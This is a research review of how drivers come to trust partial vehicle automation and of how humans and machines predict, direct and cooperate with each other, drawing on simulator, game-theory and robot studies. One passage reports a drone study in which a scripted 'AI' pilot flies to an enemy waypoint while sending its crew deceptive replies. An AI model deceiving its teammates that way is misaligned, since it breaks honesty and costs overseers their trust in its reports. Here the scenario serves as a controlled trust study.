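If half an hour of training did not prevent the crashes, ordinary instruction seems unlikely to do better. According to research that *Trust rises, attention falls* (2026) cites, most drivers learn partial automation by trial and error or from brochures and manuals, and only a minority get any instruction from a dealer.

That study compared three five-minute briefings for 55 drivers in Japan who had never used partial automation. In the basic briefing, drivers learned that the car could steer and control its speed, that they had to monitor the road, and that they had to take over if they received an alert. The second briefing explained how the cameras detect other vehicles and why they work less well in bad weather. The third focused on the system's limits and the driver's duty to step in. Everyone then had a short practice drive with the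 automation in a simulator, followed by 15 minutes on a motorway. At the end, the vehicle ahead braked harder than the automation could, and the car alerted the driver to take over.

Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 four times:

| Briefing | Before briefing | After briefing | After practice | After main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 58.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| How the system works | 50.7 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
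| Limits of the system | 52.3 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 |

Trust rose in all three groups, and the type of briefing made no significant difference. Trust rose most after the practice drive, so a few uneventful minutes of driving raised it more than any briefing did. It rose slightly even after the briefing about limits. With only 15 to 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the briefings, and it did not check whether people had absorbed them. Both of the longer briefings also mentioned bad weather and late alerts, so they differed less than their labels suggest.

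The briefings may have affected behaviour more than trust. Drivers who had heard how the system works spent more time looking at its display, and at the end they took over after a median of 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those who had heard about its limits. This may be because a list of limits teaches people to wait for the listed conditions. The simulated motorway had no fog or worn lane markings, so the drivers who had heard about limits may have seen no reason to be on guard.

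The evidence for the second half of the title is limited. Drivers whose trust grew more also reported more mind-wandering, but the correlation was weak (0.30) and rests on one question they answered after the drive. The study did not track attention over time, so it cannot show that rising trust made attention fall. The result still fits well with the Volvo experiments, where drivers also seem to have given more weight to the drive they had just had than to the class they had attended.

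### Wording and other cars

A maker can describe the same reliability in flattering or unflattering terms. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters with 30 people, nearly all students, in a simulator in Munich. On each of 16 drives, an automated car approached a junction in fog and advised the person to go straight on or to brake. The person had seven seconds to choose. The advice was always right for one group, right 75% of the time for another, and right half the time for the third. Before each drive, a short text described the system by its chance of either success or failure.

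The wording had no significant effect. Trust averaged 3.47 out of 5 after the positive texts and 3.56 after the negative ones. Reliability mattered much more, with average trust of 4.05, 3.40 and 3.09 in the three groups. People who got better advice also rated their own awareness of the situation lower.

This doesn't show that advertising is harmless, because the texts were truthful and advertising can exaggerate. A driver who reads that a system has a low chance of failure learns the same thing as one who reads that it has a high chance of success. The low-reliability group also read that its system was poor, so some of the difference between groups may come from what people read rather than what they saw. The analysis treats 480 ratings from 30 people as independent, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

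An incidental remark from the same experiment suggests that drivers may carry expectations from one system to another. Before each new drive, the experimenters told people that they would ride in a different system from a different supplier. Yet a woman in the group with perfect advice said that by the last few drives she had virtually stopped watching the road because the vehicle had been so reliable. This is one person's remark in a simulator, but a driver who moves from their own car to a hired one could easily carry over their trust in the same way.

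### After a surprise

When the car does something the driver did not predict, the driver has a chance to correct their mental model of the system. What they learn depends on whether they blame a particular weakness or the whole system.

The Volvo experiments included such a surprise. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted slowly into the next lane for the 16 drivers who had read the manual. Six of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 (31%) hit the rubbish bag, compared with 27% of the trained drivers, who had seen no such fault. Seeing the car make one clear mistake had not visibly prepared the drivers for another. Victor and colleagues suggest that what drivers learn from one kind of failure may not carry over to another, or that they had regained their trust by then. A third possible explanation is that the car steered back into its lane after 8 to 18 seconds if the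 driver did nothing, so those who waited saw it correct its own mistake.

In the Japanese simulator, trust hardly changed after the emergency at the end of the drive. This is understandable, since every briefing had said that the car would alert the driver when it needed help, and it did. The event may have been frightening, but it confirmed what drivers had been told. A silent failure, which comes without warning, contradicts that expectation much more directly. It is also easier to miss, and drivers who never notice an error have no reason to revise their expectations.

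### One driver's crash

Knowing how these systems fail does not necessarily protect a driver. Raffi Krikorian ran Uber's self-driving car division from 2015 to 2017, and his team there trained drivers to step in when a test car made a mistake. *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026), published in The Atlantic, describes how his own Tesla Model X hit a wall in the San Francisco Bay Area in the autumn of 2025, with Full Self-Driving engaged and his children on board. The car was turning on a residential street when the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over. He suffered a concussion, the children were unhurt, and the car was a write-off.

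In his account, his mental model of the system developed gradually over the years before the crash. At first he routinely used it only on highways, where he thought it made sense. Then he tried it on a local road, where it worked well enough to become a habit. After three years without a fault, he was monitoring instead of steering, although his hands were on the wheel. By his account, drives that went well built the habit, much as good lane keeping led some of the Volvo employees to trust their car to handle an obstacle.

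Krikorian also cites an IIHS study in which drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month with adaptive cruise control. Such evidence is needed to establish how common such a drift is, because a single crash is not enough. The case also does not show that a false expectation caused the crash. Krikorian believes that the system had lulled him, but he is explaining the crash after the fact, and his memory of it is hazy and comes partly from his son. Unlike most of the Volvo drivers who crashed, he tried to take control.

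The case can disprove the general claim that expertise is enough to keep a driver's expectations accurate, but this relies on this driver's own judgement that he had become complacent. He does not know what the system was doing in the last seconds before the crash and does not claim that it was the cause. Tesla's cars record the driver's hand position and reaction time, but some owners who asked for their data say they received only fragments. Without a full record, nobody can tell whether the car would have made the turn if he had left the wheel alone.

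## How driver and system predict each other

A driver's mental model predicts what the car will do. When the driver and the system share control of the car, the software also has to predict what the driver will do, and the best action for each depends on what the other does. The best-known theory of how partners manage this comes from research on people working together.

### Joint activity

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements: the partners must agree to work together, be able to predict each other, be able to redirect each other and maintain common ground. A companion chapter, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), develops the theory from studies of conversation, relay races, football coaching and driving in traffic.

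The agreement is usually tacit. Each partner gives up some short-term goals for the joint activity, and a partner who means to drop out has to tell the others. The chapter gives the example of Bob, who doesn't know the way home from a party and follows Alice's car. Alice has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid gaps in traffic that Bob can't follow her through. If they haven't properly agreed on this, small surprises can separate them. Bob sees Alice take several side streets, decides she is lost and turns off. Or Bob takes a wrong turn, and Alice concludes that he now knows the way. A driving system that fails silently breaks the same rule, because it stops doing its part without alerting the driver.

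Mutual predictability means that each partner can predict the other's next actions well enough to plan around them. It depends largely on common ground, the relevant knowledge and assumptions that the partners share. Common ground lets a relay runner say "stick" instead of explaining that the baton is coming. It includes what the partners knew at the start, what has happened since and what they can both see now. Klein and colleagues describe common ground as a process rather than a stock of facts, since partners have to keep checking and repairing it.

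A driver and their own car build up a shared history. If the car has pulled back in behind lorries in the same way fifty times, the driver will expect it to do so again, at least until a software update changes how it drives. Strangers in traffic have no such history, so they rely on rules, conventions and signals such as brake lights.

The theory is supported by worked examples rather than experiments, and most of its examples of machines come from aviation. In one, an autopilot compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. The crew learns of the problem only when the autopilot nears its limit, and then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Lane centring that compensates for a rising crosswind without alerting the driver could cause a similar surprise.

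*Ten challenges* also warns that the more a machine adapts to people, the less predictable it may become, and that people may then hesitate to adapt to it. If a car learns that its driver likes to overtake early and starts pulling out sooner, the driver has to learn the car's timing again.

### What breaks in a motorway merge

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, make interdependence central to design. In their approach, coactive design, each partner should be observable, predictable and directable. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already called for two of these qualities, arguing that users should be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they need to.

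Suppose a car with partial automation (Level 2) is in the right-hand lane of a motorway, and a lorry is coming down the slip road beside it. The car can slow down, keep its speed or move left. Any of these may work, provided the driver and the system don't attempt different ones.

If the system is not observable, the driver can't tell whether it has detected the lorry. When the car slows slightly, it might be starting to make room or responding to a speed limit. The driver can wait to find out, as some of the Volvo employees did for too long, or take over from a system that may have been about to do the right thing.

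Suppose a display shows that the system has detected the lorry, but at earlier merges the car has sometimes braked and sometimes changed lanes. The driver steers left to make room just as the car brakes, and ends up moving slowly in the faster lane with traffic closing from behind. The software has the same difficulty predicting a driver who sometimes steers and sometimes waits.

Common ground can fail even when both partners are consistent. For example, a driver may have read a sign saying that a lorry's lane ends in 200 metres, while the system has no record of it. The driver expects the lorry to pull out, but the system predicts that it will stay in its lane. Both predictions are reasonable given the information behind them, but the driver will wrongly expect the car to slow down.

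Directability matters once the driver has noticed the problem. Suppose the driver turns the wheel a little to gain half a metre of room from a lorry alongside. If the car's lane centring switches off at any such input, as in the Tesla and General Motors systems that Mueller and colleagues asked owners about, the driver must then do all the steering while still next to the lorry.

### Horse and rider

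*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003), a NASA report, proposed the horse as a model for automated vehicles. A horse can see and follow a path by itself, but the rider decides where to go. The rider directs the horse closely on a tight rein and leaves more to the horse on a loose one.

Engineers turned this into a way of driving called H-Mode. In one version, the driver holds a joystick that transmits force in both directions, so driver and automation can sense each other's input. *The H-Metaphor as an example for cooperative vehicle driving* (2011) describes the aim as automation that could drive almost alone but keeps the driver active. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* compares H-Mode with Conduct-by-Wire, a design in which the driver orders whole manoeuvres through a special interface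 and the automation carries them out. H-Mode also lets the driver and automation share the steering.

The comparison with a horse and rider is apt in several ways. Both perceive the path, and either may notice something the other has missed. They influence each other continuously through the reins, and the rider can take more or less control without a sudden handover. Riders also learn how a particular horse behaves instead of assuming all horses are alike.

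The comparison with horses is less helpful on trust. In Science News' *How understanding horses could inspire more trustworthy robots*, the roboticist Eakta Jain compares full automation (Level 5) to horses that take their riders home, and says that people trust such horses with their lives. But a horse avoids walking into a wall to protect itself, while a Level 2 car avoids only what its makers have equipped it to detect and avoid. A driver who thinks of the car as a horse might assume that it also has an instinct to protect itself.

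Researchers on a project at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) raise a different objection, arguing that a human is a better model for future automated vehicles than a horse. Wendy Ju, the project's partner investigator, calls this the "Husband-metaphor". Ju trusts her husband to drive, but from the passenger seat she still suggests routes and points out hazards he may have missed. If his foot leaves the accelerator and hovers over the brake, she can also tell that he has probably seen the pedestrian ahead and may be about to stop.

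The hovering foot is a good example of observability because it shows what the driver has noticed and what he may do next. Ju understands it easily because she would brake the same way. *Ten challenges* points out that people often use their own thinking to predict a teammate, and that this seldom works with machines. A car has no equivalent gesture, so designers have to invent a signal that serves the same purpose, and drivers have to learn it.

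The husband is also a poor model for a Level 2 car, because he is responsible for the driving and Ju, as the passenger, is free to look out of the side window. The rider's role is closer to that of a Level 2 driver. The passenger's role suits higher levels of automation, the levels QUT had in mind.

### Prediction in a circle

Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road, and the driver and an automatic steering system both have to steer around the pedestrian. The driver would be wise to steer the same way as the system. But the system's steering depends on its prediction of what the driver will do, so the driver has to predict what the system will predict about the driver, and so on without end.

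*Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, a review by Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), presents this problem as two equations. One gives the driver's best steering in terms of the system's best steering, and the other does the reverse, so solving either requires the solution to the other. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several ways to resolve this circularity.

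The scores in this example are invented. The first number in each cell is the driver's score, and the second shows how well the result meets the designers' goals for the system. The driver slightly prefers to go right, while the system's planned path runs to the left. If they steer in opposite directions, their inputs cancel out and the car goes straight on, which is a bad result for both.

| | System steers left | System steers right |
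|---|---|---|
| **Driver steers left** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver steers right** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same moment, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing alone. Both steering left and both steering right are equilibria, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random, going its preferred way 60% of the time. They then clash in 52% of cases, and each scores only 1.2 on average.

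In a leader-follower solution, or Stackelberg equilibrium, one side commits first and the other responds. If the driver leads and steers right, the system's best response is to steer right too, which gives the driver a score of 3 and the system 2. If the system leads, both go left, and the driver gets 2 and the system 3. Even the follower does better than with random choices, so having a leader matters more than which side leads.

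However, the driver and the system must agree on who leads. If both act as leaders, the driver steers right, the system steers left and the car hits the pedestrian. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a test of a similar conflict between two vehicles, which approach an intersection with software that gives each the leader's role.

### How hard to steer

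Real steering also varies in degree. In *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, Na and Cole simulated a driver who swerves right while an automatic system swerves left. A much simpler version, again with invented numbers, shows how their method works.

Let *d* be how far the driver's steering alone would move the car to the right, and *s* how far the system's steering alone would move it to the left, both in metres. The car ends up *d* − *s* to the right of where it started. The driver wants to be 1 metre to the right and dislikes both missing that target and having to steer:

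driver's cost = (d − s − 1)² + d²

For any given *s*, this cost is lowest when d = (1 + s) / 2. The system has a target 1 metre to the left and a matching cost, so its best response is s = (1 + d) / 2. Each formula depends on the other's result, the same circularity as before, but substituting one into the other gives d = 1 and s = 1. This is the only pair in which each value is the best response to the other.

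The same two costs give different results under different assumptions about how the partners treat each other:

| Assumption | Driver steers right | System steers left | Car ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | in the middle |
| Both respond at once (Nash) | 1.0 | 1.0 | in the middle |
| Driver leads (Stackelberg) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 to the left |
| Each also counts the other's path error (Pareto) | 0 | 0 | in the middle |

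In the second row, each side compensates for the other. Each begins steering at 0.5, meets resistance from the other, and increases its steering to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards 1. Both end up steering twice as hard as in the first row for the same result.

In the third row, the car moves towards the system's target even though the driver leads. The driver knows that the system will counter any extra steering, so some of the effort is not worth making. The driver ends up further from their own target than in the second row, but with a lower total cost (1.8 against 2). Leading got the driver's preferred direction in the earlier table because the follower's best response was to go along, whereas here its best response is to push back.

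Na and Cole found the same pattern with a realistic model of a car travelling at 72 km/h. When driver and system put equal weight on their own paths, the car stayed midway between the two paths in every case except when the driver led. In that case it moved towards the system's path. Giving the driver's path more weight brought the car closer to it, but the driver and the system then both steered harder.

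The pedestrian is in the middle of the road, but the model contains only the two target paths and no obstacle, so it treats a compromise between left and right as reasonable. Even in the cooperative solution, where driver and system take account of each other's goals, both do nothing. A safe system would have to settle on one side, which is the problem in the two-by-two table, before deciding how hard to steer.

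Drivers seem to respond to the system's steering to some extent. In *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model* (Na and Cole, 2022), six people drove in a simulator while an automatic system intervened in the steering. The Nash model described three of them better than a conventional model in which the driver ignores the system's strategy, and the two models did equally well for the other three. With so few drivers, this is weak evidence that people differ. A good fit also does not show that drivers reason about equilibria, since a driver who pushes harder when the wheel pushes back would steer in much the same way.

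Engineers now use both kinds of solution in shared-control designs. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) describes two designs for lane changes, one in which the driver leads and the automation follows the driver's intended path, and another that uses a Nash equilibrium and shifts authority between driver and automation as the risk changes. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) applies the Nash approach to returning control to the driver. According to *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a leader-follower model has the advantage that a machine can allow for how its own actions change what the person does. The calculation is harder, however, because one optimisation is nested inside another.

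None of this helps much if the software is wrong about the driver's goal. In Na and Cole's game-theoretic solutions, the driver and the system each need to know the other's target path, and Wang, Na and colleagues warn that cooperation can fail if the system misjudges the driver's intention. Na and Cole suggest that the driver could learn the system's target path from force on the steering wheel. The system also needs information from the driver.

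### Warning the car about another driver

*Hybrid Eyes* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, built by researchers at Honda and Eindhoven University of Technology, that lets the driver pass a prediction directly to the automation. In one example, a slow lorry is in a lane that is about to end. The automation predicts from the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles that the lorry will drive straight on, but the driver can see that the lorry will have to force its way into the car's lane. To warn the system, the driver looks at the lorry and taps the steering wheel twice. An eye tracker identifies the lorry, a sound confirms the choice and the lorry turns red on a display. The software then adds a possible lane change by the lorry to its forecast and re-evaluates its own plan.

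The driver therefore helps with prediction, the second of the four levels of cooperation, and leaves the decision and the steering to the car. Fifteen people, 13 of them men, tried this in a motorway simulator with driving software that Honda had already demonstrated on public roads. Each had three 12-minute sessions, with the warning system only in the second. The traffic included tailgating cars, a drunk driver and a lorry merging from a closed lane.

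The car drove better with the driver's help. It came within two seconds of a vehicle ahead an average of 4.8 times per session, compared with 7.0 without help, and it spent a fifth less time that close. It also had more time to react before drawing level with other vehicles.

Participants' questionnaire answers showed no significant difference in trust between the three sessions, overall or on any of the six scales. Their ratings of the experience were also similar, at 4.69 and 4.65 in the two sessions without the system and 4.90 with it. With 15 participants, the study could have been too small to detect a modest effect. The software already reacted safely once another vehicle moved over, so there may have been little room for improvement. Technical problems with the simulated steering may also have reduced trust in all three sessions.

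The interviews suggest another reason. Only 48.7% of the drivers' warnings changed what the car did. In the other cases, either no change was necessary or the software ignored the warning, for example because the other vehicle was more than 100 metres away or would have had to cross a solid line illegally. Drivers could not tell these cases apart. Eleven of the 15 said that the car's behaviour after a warning was sometimes unclear, and nine were annoyed or confused when nothing noticeable happened. Five disliked it when the car changed course at once.

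The taps thus gave drivers some influence over the car but did not make it more predictable. They also reminded drivers of what the car couldn't do. Four participants felt obliged to keep helping, which made the car seem less capable, and one said, "If I start indicating all the time, it does not feel automated."

In this study, a car that took hints from its driver drove more cautiously but gained no measurable trust. This is relevant to the claim that a car gains trust by acting on what its driver wants. But the drivers had to anticipate the lane closure themselves and then hint at it to the car, so the study does not show how people would react to a car that noticed the closing lane without help.

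### Give-and-take between drivers

Driver and system must also deal with people in other cars, who make their own predictions. At a narrow bridge, drivers often take turns because each expects the other to return the favour. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested how driver assistance affects this habit.

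Researchers recruited 300 people online and put them in pairs. In each of ten rounds, each person remotely drove a small robot car along a single-lane road towards the other's car. The faster they arrived, the more they earned, up to $1.50 a round. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75%.

This is the game of chicken. Say that a clear run is worth 3 and that swerving costs 1:

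| Your score | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight, manual driving | 0 (crash) | 3 |
| You go straight, automatic steering | 2 | 3 |
| You swerve | 2 | 2 |

In manual driving, the best choice depends on what the other driver will do. Two drivers who take turns swerving score 5 each over two rounds, compared with 4 each if both always swerve. Automatic steering swerves at the last moment, so two drivers who both go straight score 2 each instead of crashing. Going straight is then at least as good as swerving whatever the other driver does, so neither driver needs to predict the other. But if both always go straight, each again scores only 4 over two rounds.

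Shirado and colleagues gave some pairs automatic braking, which stopped the car once before an obstacle but left the driver to decide what to do next. Other pairs had automatic steering or both systems. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!"

| Share of rounds | Manual | Automatic braking | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver gave way, no messages | 34.6% | 48.6% | 4.7% |
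| Drivers took turns, no messages | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Drivers took turns, with messages | 24.7% | 32.0% | 0% |

Automatic braking made people more likely to give way, probably because it gave them time to coordinate. With automatic steering, people rarely gave way, and being able to send messages did not help because they seldom sent any. Automatic steering did reduce collisions, which had occurred in 10.7% of the manual rounds without messages. In a further experiment with 60 people, some pairs lost their automatic steering halfway through, and their cooperation remained impaired afterwards.

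For pairs with both systems, an automatic swerve delayed drivers more than a voluntary one, so they again did better to give way if the other driver was going straight. Without messages, these pairs behaved much like those with automatic braking alone. But even when they could send messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds. Restoring the incentive to yield was apparently not enough to make people take turns.

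In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism in a Coordination Experiment*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) compared real robot cars with virtual ones, using 240 people in 120 pairs. No one could get hurt, but people driving the real robots had fewer conflicts and took turns more often, which suggests that consequences in the physical world encourage cooperation. When the real cars had automatic steering, its effect outweighed this benefit.

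The 2025 paper cautions against generalising too far from a simple game, and it studies coordination between people rather than driving systems themselves. On a motorway, few drivers would aim at another car and count on an emergency system to swerve, since it might fail. Two drivers who meet at a merge will also probably never meet again, so they can't reciprocate as the players could. The finding about incentives is more likely to apply to driving. People gave way partly because they had to work out what would happen if they didn't, and a driver whose car handles every merge no longer has to work that out.

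## Partners that follow commands literally and partners that anticipate

Drivers and cars can predict each other only to a limited extent, so drivers also rely on commands, such as a set speed, a turn of the wheel or a spoken request. A car that follows commands literally carries out each one exactly as given, without inferring what the driver wanted to achieve. A car that anticipates acts on a need, or prepares for it, before the driver has expressed it. A car can also combine the two approaches by waiting for a command but interpreting it according to what the driver probably meant.

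### What counts as literal

Suppose a driver on an open motorway sets the speed to 110 km/h, and a lorry then merges ahead at 85 km/h. Ordinary cruise control holds 110 until the driver brakes. Adaptive cruise control slows down, but without inferring anything about this driver. Its makers defined the command to mean 110 km/h or whatever lower speed keeps a set gap, and the car follows that definition exactly. A system can therefore be both sensible and literal, provided its designers foresaw the situation. Adaptive cruise control would stop being literal if it moved left because this driver usually overtakes lorries.

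Suppose the driver tells the car to take the next exit, but the police have closed it. A literal car cannot obey. It can report the closure and drive on, but to do more, it must guess why the driver wanted to leave the motorway. A driver heading for a town would probably take the following exit, while one who needs a toilet might prefer the next service area. However, once the car has passed the closed exit, the following one becomes "the next exit", so a car that kept applying the command literally would take it without guessing. The definition of literalness doesn't specify when the car should fix the meaning of "next".

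In the third case, a driver asks, "Can you slow down a bit?" Taken literally, this is a question about the car's abilities, and the correct response is to answer yes and keep the same speed. Unlike the first two commands, which left something out, this one has a literal meaning that the driver never intended.

These cases support the first of the four premises, that a driver's commands never fully specify what the driver wants. Designers can supply the missing part in advance, as they did with adaptive cruise control, or the car can infer it during the drive. Otherwise the driver has to notice what is missing and give another command.

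### Requests that don't sound like requests

Linguists call the third case an indirect speech act, in which a speaker performs one act through another. *Can you pass that tool?* (Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from the philosopher John Searle. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a question that serves as a request, and "This soup needs salt" is an opinion that may also be a request if the listener is sitting next to the salt.

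The two examples pose different problems for a machine. "Can you" is a conventional way of asking, so designers can handle it with a fixed rule that turns the question into a command. The remark about the soup has no such phrase to mark it as a request. In a car, "That van's a bit close" might be a request to slow down, a request to move over or a complaint about the van's driver. The system can only tell which from the context, and sometimes the context isn't enough.

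People do make indirect requests of robots, though perhaps less often than they do of each other. In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues had 33 people arrange a model room and then teach a person and a humanoid robot to copy the arrangement at full size. A hidden operator always controlled the robot, but the experimenters told about half of the participants that it was autonomous. In that group, 12 of 17 people used at least one indirect request with the human learner, and only 5 of 17 did so with the robot. Among those who knew that a person was operating the robot, 8 of 16 did so with the human learner and 9 of 16 with the robot.

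Bennett and colleagues conclude that people are equally polite to humans and robots. They found no difference in the share of indirect instructions, and the contrast between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Still, people seem to have become more direct with the supposedly autonomous robot, which is the one most like a car. Drivers who think of the car as a machine may also become more direct.

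Drivers give most of their commands by hand and foot, and these can be just as ambiguous. A small turn of the wheel may be a correction or an attempt to take over.

### A robot that took people at their word

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people lose trust in a partner that follows commands literally. They had 36 people, mostly students, work across a table from a robot with a head and one arm. Each person worked with the robot to build a structure from foam bricks, sort nine cubes and sand the sides of a six-sided block that the robot held and turned. Only the participant knew the goal, so they had to direct the robot by talking to it.

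This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which people secretly control the robot. One experimenter moved the arm from behind a one-way mirror. Another sat beside the robot and chose its replies on a laptop, but participants believed this person was there to press the emergency button.

The robot understood indirect requests from half of the participants but acted only on direct commands from the other half. When a participant in the second group asked whether the robot could move something, it replied, "Yes, I can do that," and stayed still. If someone in that group proposed moving on to the third column of cubes, it answered, "It's a good suggestion," and again did nothing.

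After each job, participants rated how capable and reliable the robot seemed. They gave higher ratings to the robot that understood indirect requests (coefficient 1.105, p = 0.025). In Zhang and colleagues' model, this means that the odds of a person giving a higher rating rather than a lower one were about three times as great with that robot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 7.9 times. The effects were larger for feeling that person and robot shared a goal (about ten times the odds) and for seeing the robot as humanlike (about fifteen times).

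This supports the third premise, that a partner gains trust by filling the gap and loses it by failing to. But the literal robot was also misleading, because a person who hears "It's a good suggestion" has reason to expect that something will happen. Many participants in that group first assumed that the robot had misheard them, and repeated the same indirect request slowly, word by word. If the robot had replied "Please tell me directly what to do", it would have been just as literal and might have lost less trust. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask for clear, direct instructions at the start.

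The robot that understood requests relied on a person to interpret them and made no mistakes, so the experiment compares perfect interpretation with none. *Enhancing Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, a summary of the same experiment by Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, reports that participants worried that misinterpretations in real settings would lead to mistrust. Neither robot acted before someone had spoken, so the result applies to understanding requests and doesn't extend to anticipation.

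In interviews, several people in the literal group said that the problem would fade once they got used to the robot. They did not expect it to adapt to them, and one still considered it capable and reliable as long as some wording would get it to do the job. Most of the group began using direct commands, though they sometimes slipped back into indirect ones by accident. One person understood the limitation but kept speaking indirectly.

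Participants also preferred direct commands for high-risk tasks, because an unambiguous instruction matters more there. The two who explained this in the interviews had worked only with the literal robot, and the riskiest task in the experiment was sanding a block, so they were giving an opinion about tasks they had not tried. Their opinion is plausible for driving, where misreading a remark about a van could send the car into another lane, while misreading one about the temperature would do little harm.

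Having to rephrase a command also matters more at speed. A participant who needed three attempts to get a brick moved lost a few seconds, but a car at 110 km/h travels about 300 metres while its driver spends ten seconds getting it to slow down.

### A pilot that never volunteered anything

*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 60 people in 30 simulated drone crews. Each crew had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, who flew a drone past targets and communicated by text chat. The pilot was supposedly an AI, but an experimenter played the part from a script. The pilot answered questions about its own job but never volunteered information during the missions, so the study may not test anticipation directly.

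Bhatti and colleagues counted how often crew members sent each other information nobody had asked for. A navigator might send the pilot the speed and altitude limits for the next waypoint. The first of the five missions went normally. In the other four, screens lost data or went dark, a communication link failed, and the pilot itself malfunctioned. In one failure, the pilot flew to an enemy waypoint while sending deceptive replies. Participants rated their trust in each teammate after the first and fifth missions.

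Trust in the pilot fell, while trust between the two humans tended to rise. One exception was that navigators trusted photographers more after the normal mission than after the failures. The humans also volunteered more information once failures began. People's trust in a partner may have depended on whether that partner shared information.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of anticipation on trust, because the pilot also malfunctioned. A teammate that flies to an enemy waypoint and lies about it would lose trust however much information it volunteered at other times. The experiment also had no comparison pilot that volunteered information. Researchers would need to compare two pilots with identical faults, only one of which offered information unasked.

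The link is weak even between the humans. For his master's thesis on the same experiment, *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust*, Bhatti (2021) compared how much information one human volunteered with how much the other trusted them in 28 of the crews. The correlations were −0.02, 0.06 and 0.17, none of them significant. A more elaborate analysis found a positive link during the missions with failures, but only for moderate amounts of information, and the whole model explained about 11% of the variation in trust. Bhatti also points out that cause and effect could be reversed, since people may volunteer more to someone they already trust.

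During the practice mission, the pilot volunteered information to a third of the crews, to teach them to do the same, but stopped when the real missions began. Comparing these crews with the others would be a better test, because they had already seen the pilot anticipate their needs. Bhatti's main analysis pools all the training groups, so it doesn't show whether these crews judged the silent pilot more harshly.

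### Robots that act before anyone asks

Experiments with anticipatory robots compare a reactive version of a robot, which waits for the person's action or command, with an anticipatory version of the same robot, which predicts it and starts early. The studies examine fluency, meaning how smoothly the person's and robot's actions fit together, and some also examine trust separately.

In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) had 32 people build ten carts with a robot in a simulated factory. The person brought the parts to a workbench, and the robot fetched the tool to join them. The reactive robot waited to see which parts arrived. The anticipatory robot learned what usually came next and fetched a tool in advance when the likely saving outweighed the risk of bringing the wrong one.

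For each cart, people's parts waited a total of about 10.4 seconds for a tool with the anticipatory robot, compared with 14.6 seconds with the reactive robot. People rated the anticipatory robot's contribution to fluency at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the reactive robot, and its commitment to the team at 5.0, compared with 2.8. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot to act correctly and on time. Both gave it an average trust score above 6, which left little room for the anticipatory robot to score higher.

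The following year, Hoffman and Breazeal (2008), in *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, repeated the comparison with a physical robot, a desk lamp on a moving arm. Thirty-three people had to get the lamp to shine the right colour at the right place, in a sequence of eight steps that they repeated many times. They directed it with hand position and words such as "come" and "red". The anticipatory lamp learned the sequence and began to move and change colour before the command. Fluency rose significantly, but the rise in trust, about half a point, was not significant.

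In the third experiment, reported in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Huang and Mutlu had 24 people order fruit smoothies from a robot arm, choosing one ingredient at a time from a menu of twelve. The anticipatory version used the customer's gaze to predict their next choice and moved towards that fruit. Everyone used the robot both with and without anticipation.

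| Experiment and measure | Reactive robot | Anticipatory robot | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and Breazeal, factory: contribution to fluency (1–7) | 4.1 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Factory: trust (1–7) | 6 to 7 | 6 to 7 | No |
| Hoffman and Breazeal, lamp: fluency (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.93 | Yes |
| Lamp: trust (1–7) | 4.90 | 5.42 | No |
| Lamp: time for the whole task | 1,402 s | 1,196 s | Yes |
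| Huang and Mutlu, smoothies: time from request to grasp | 8.80 s | 6.29 s | Yes |

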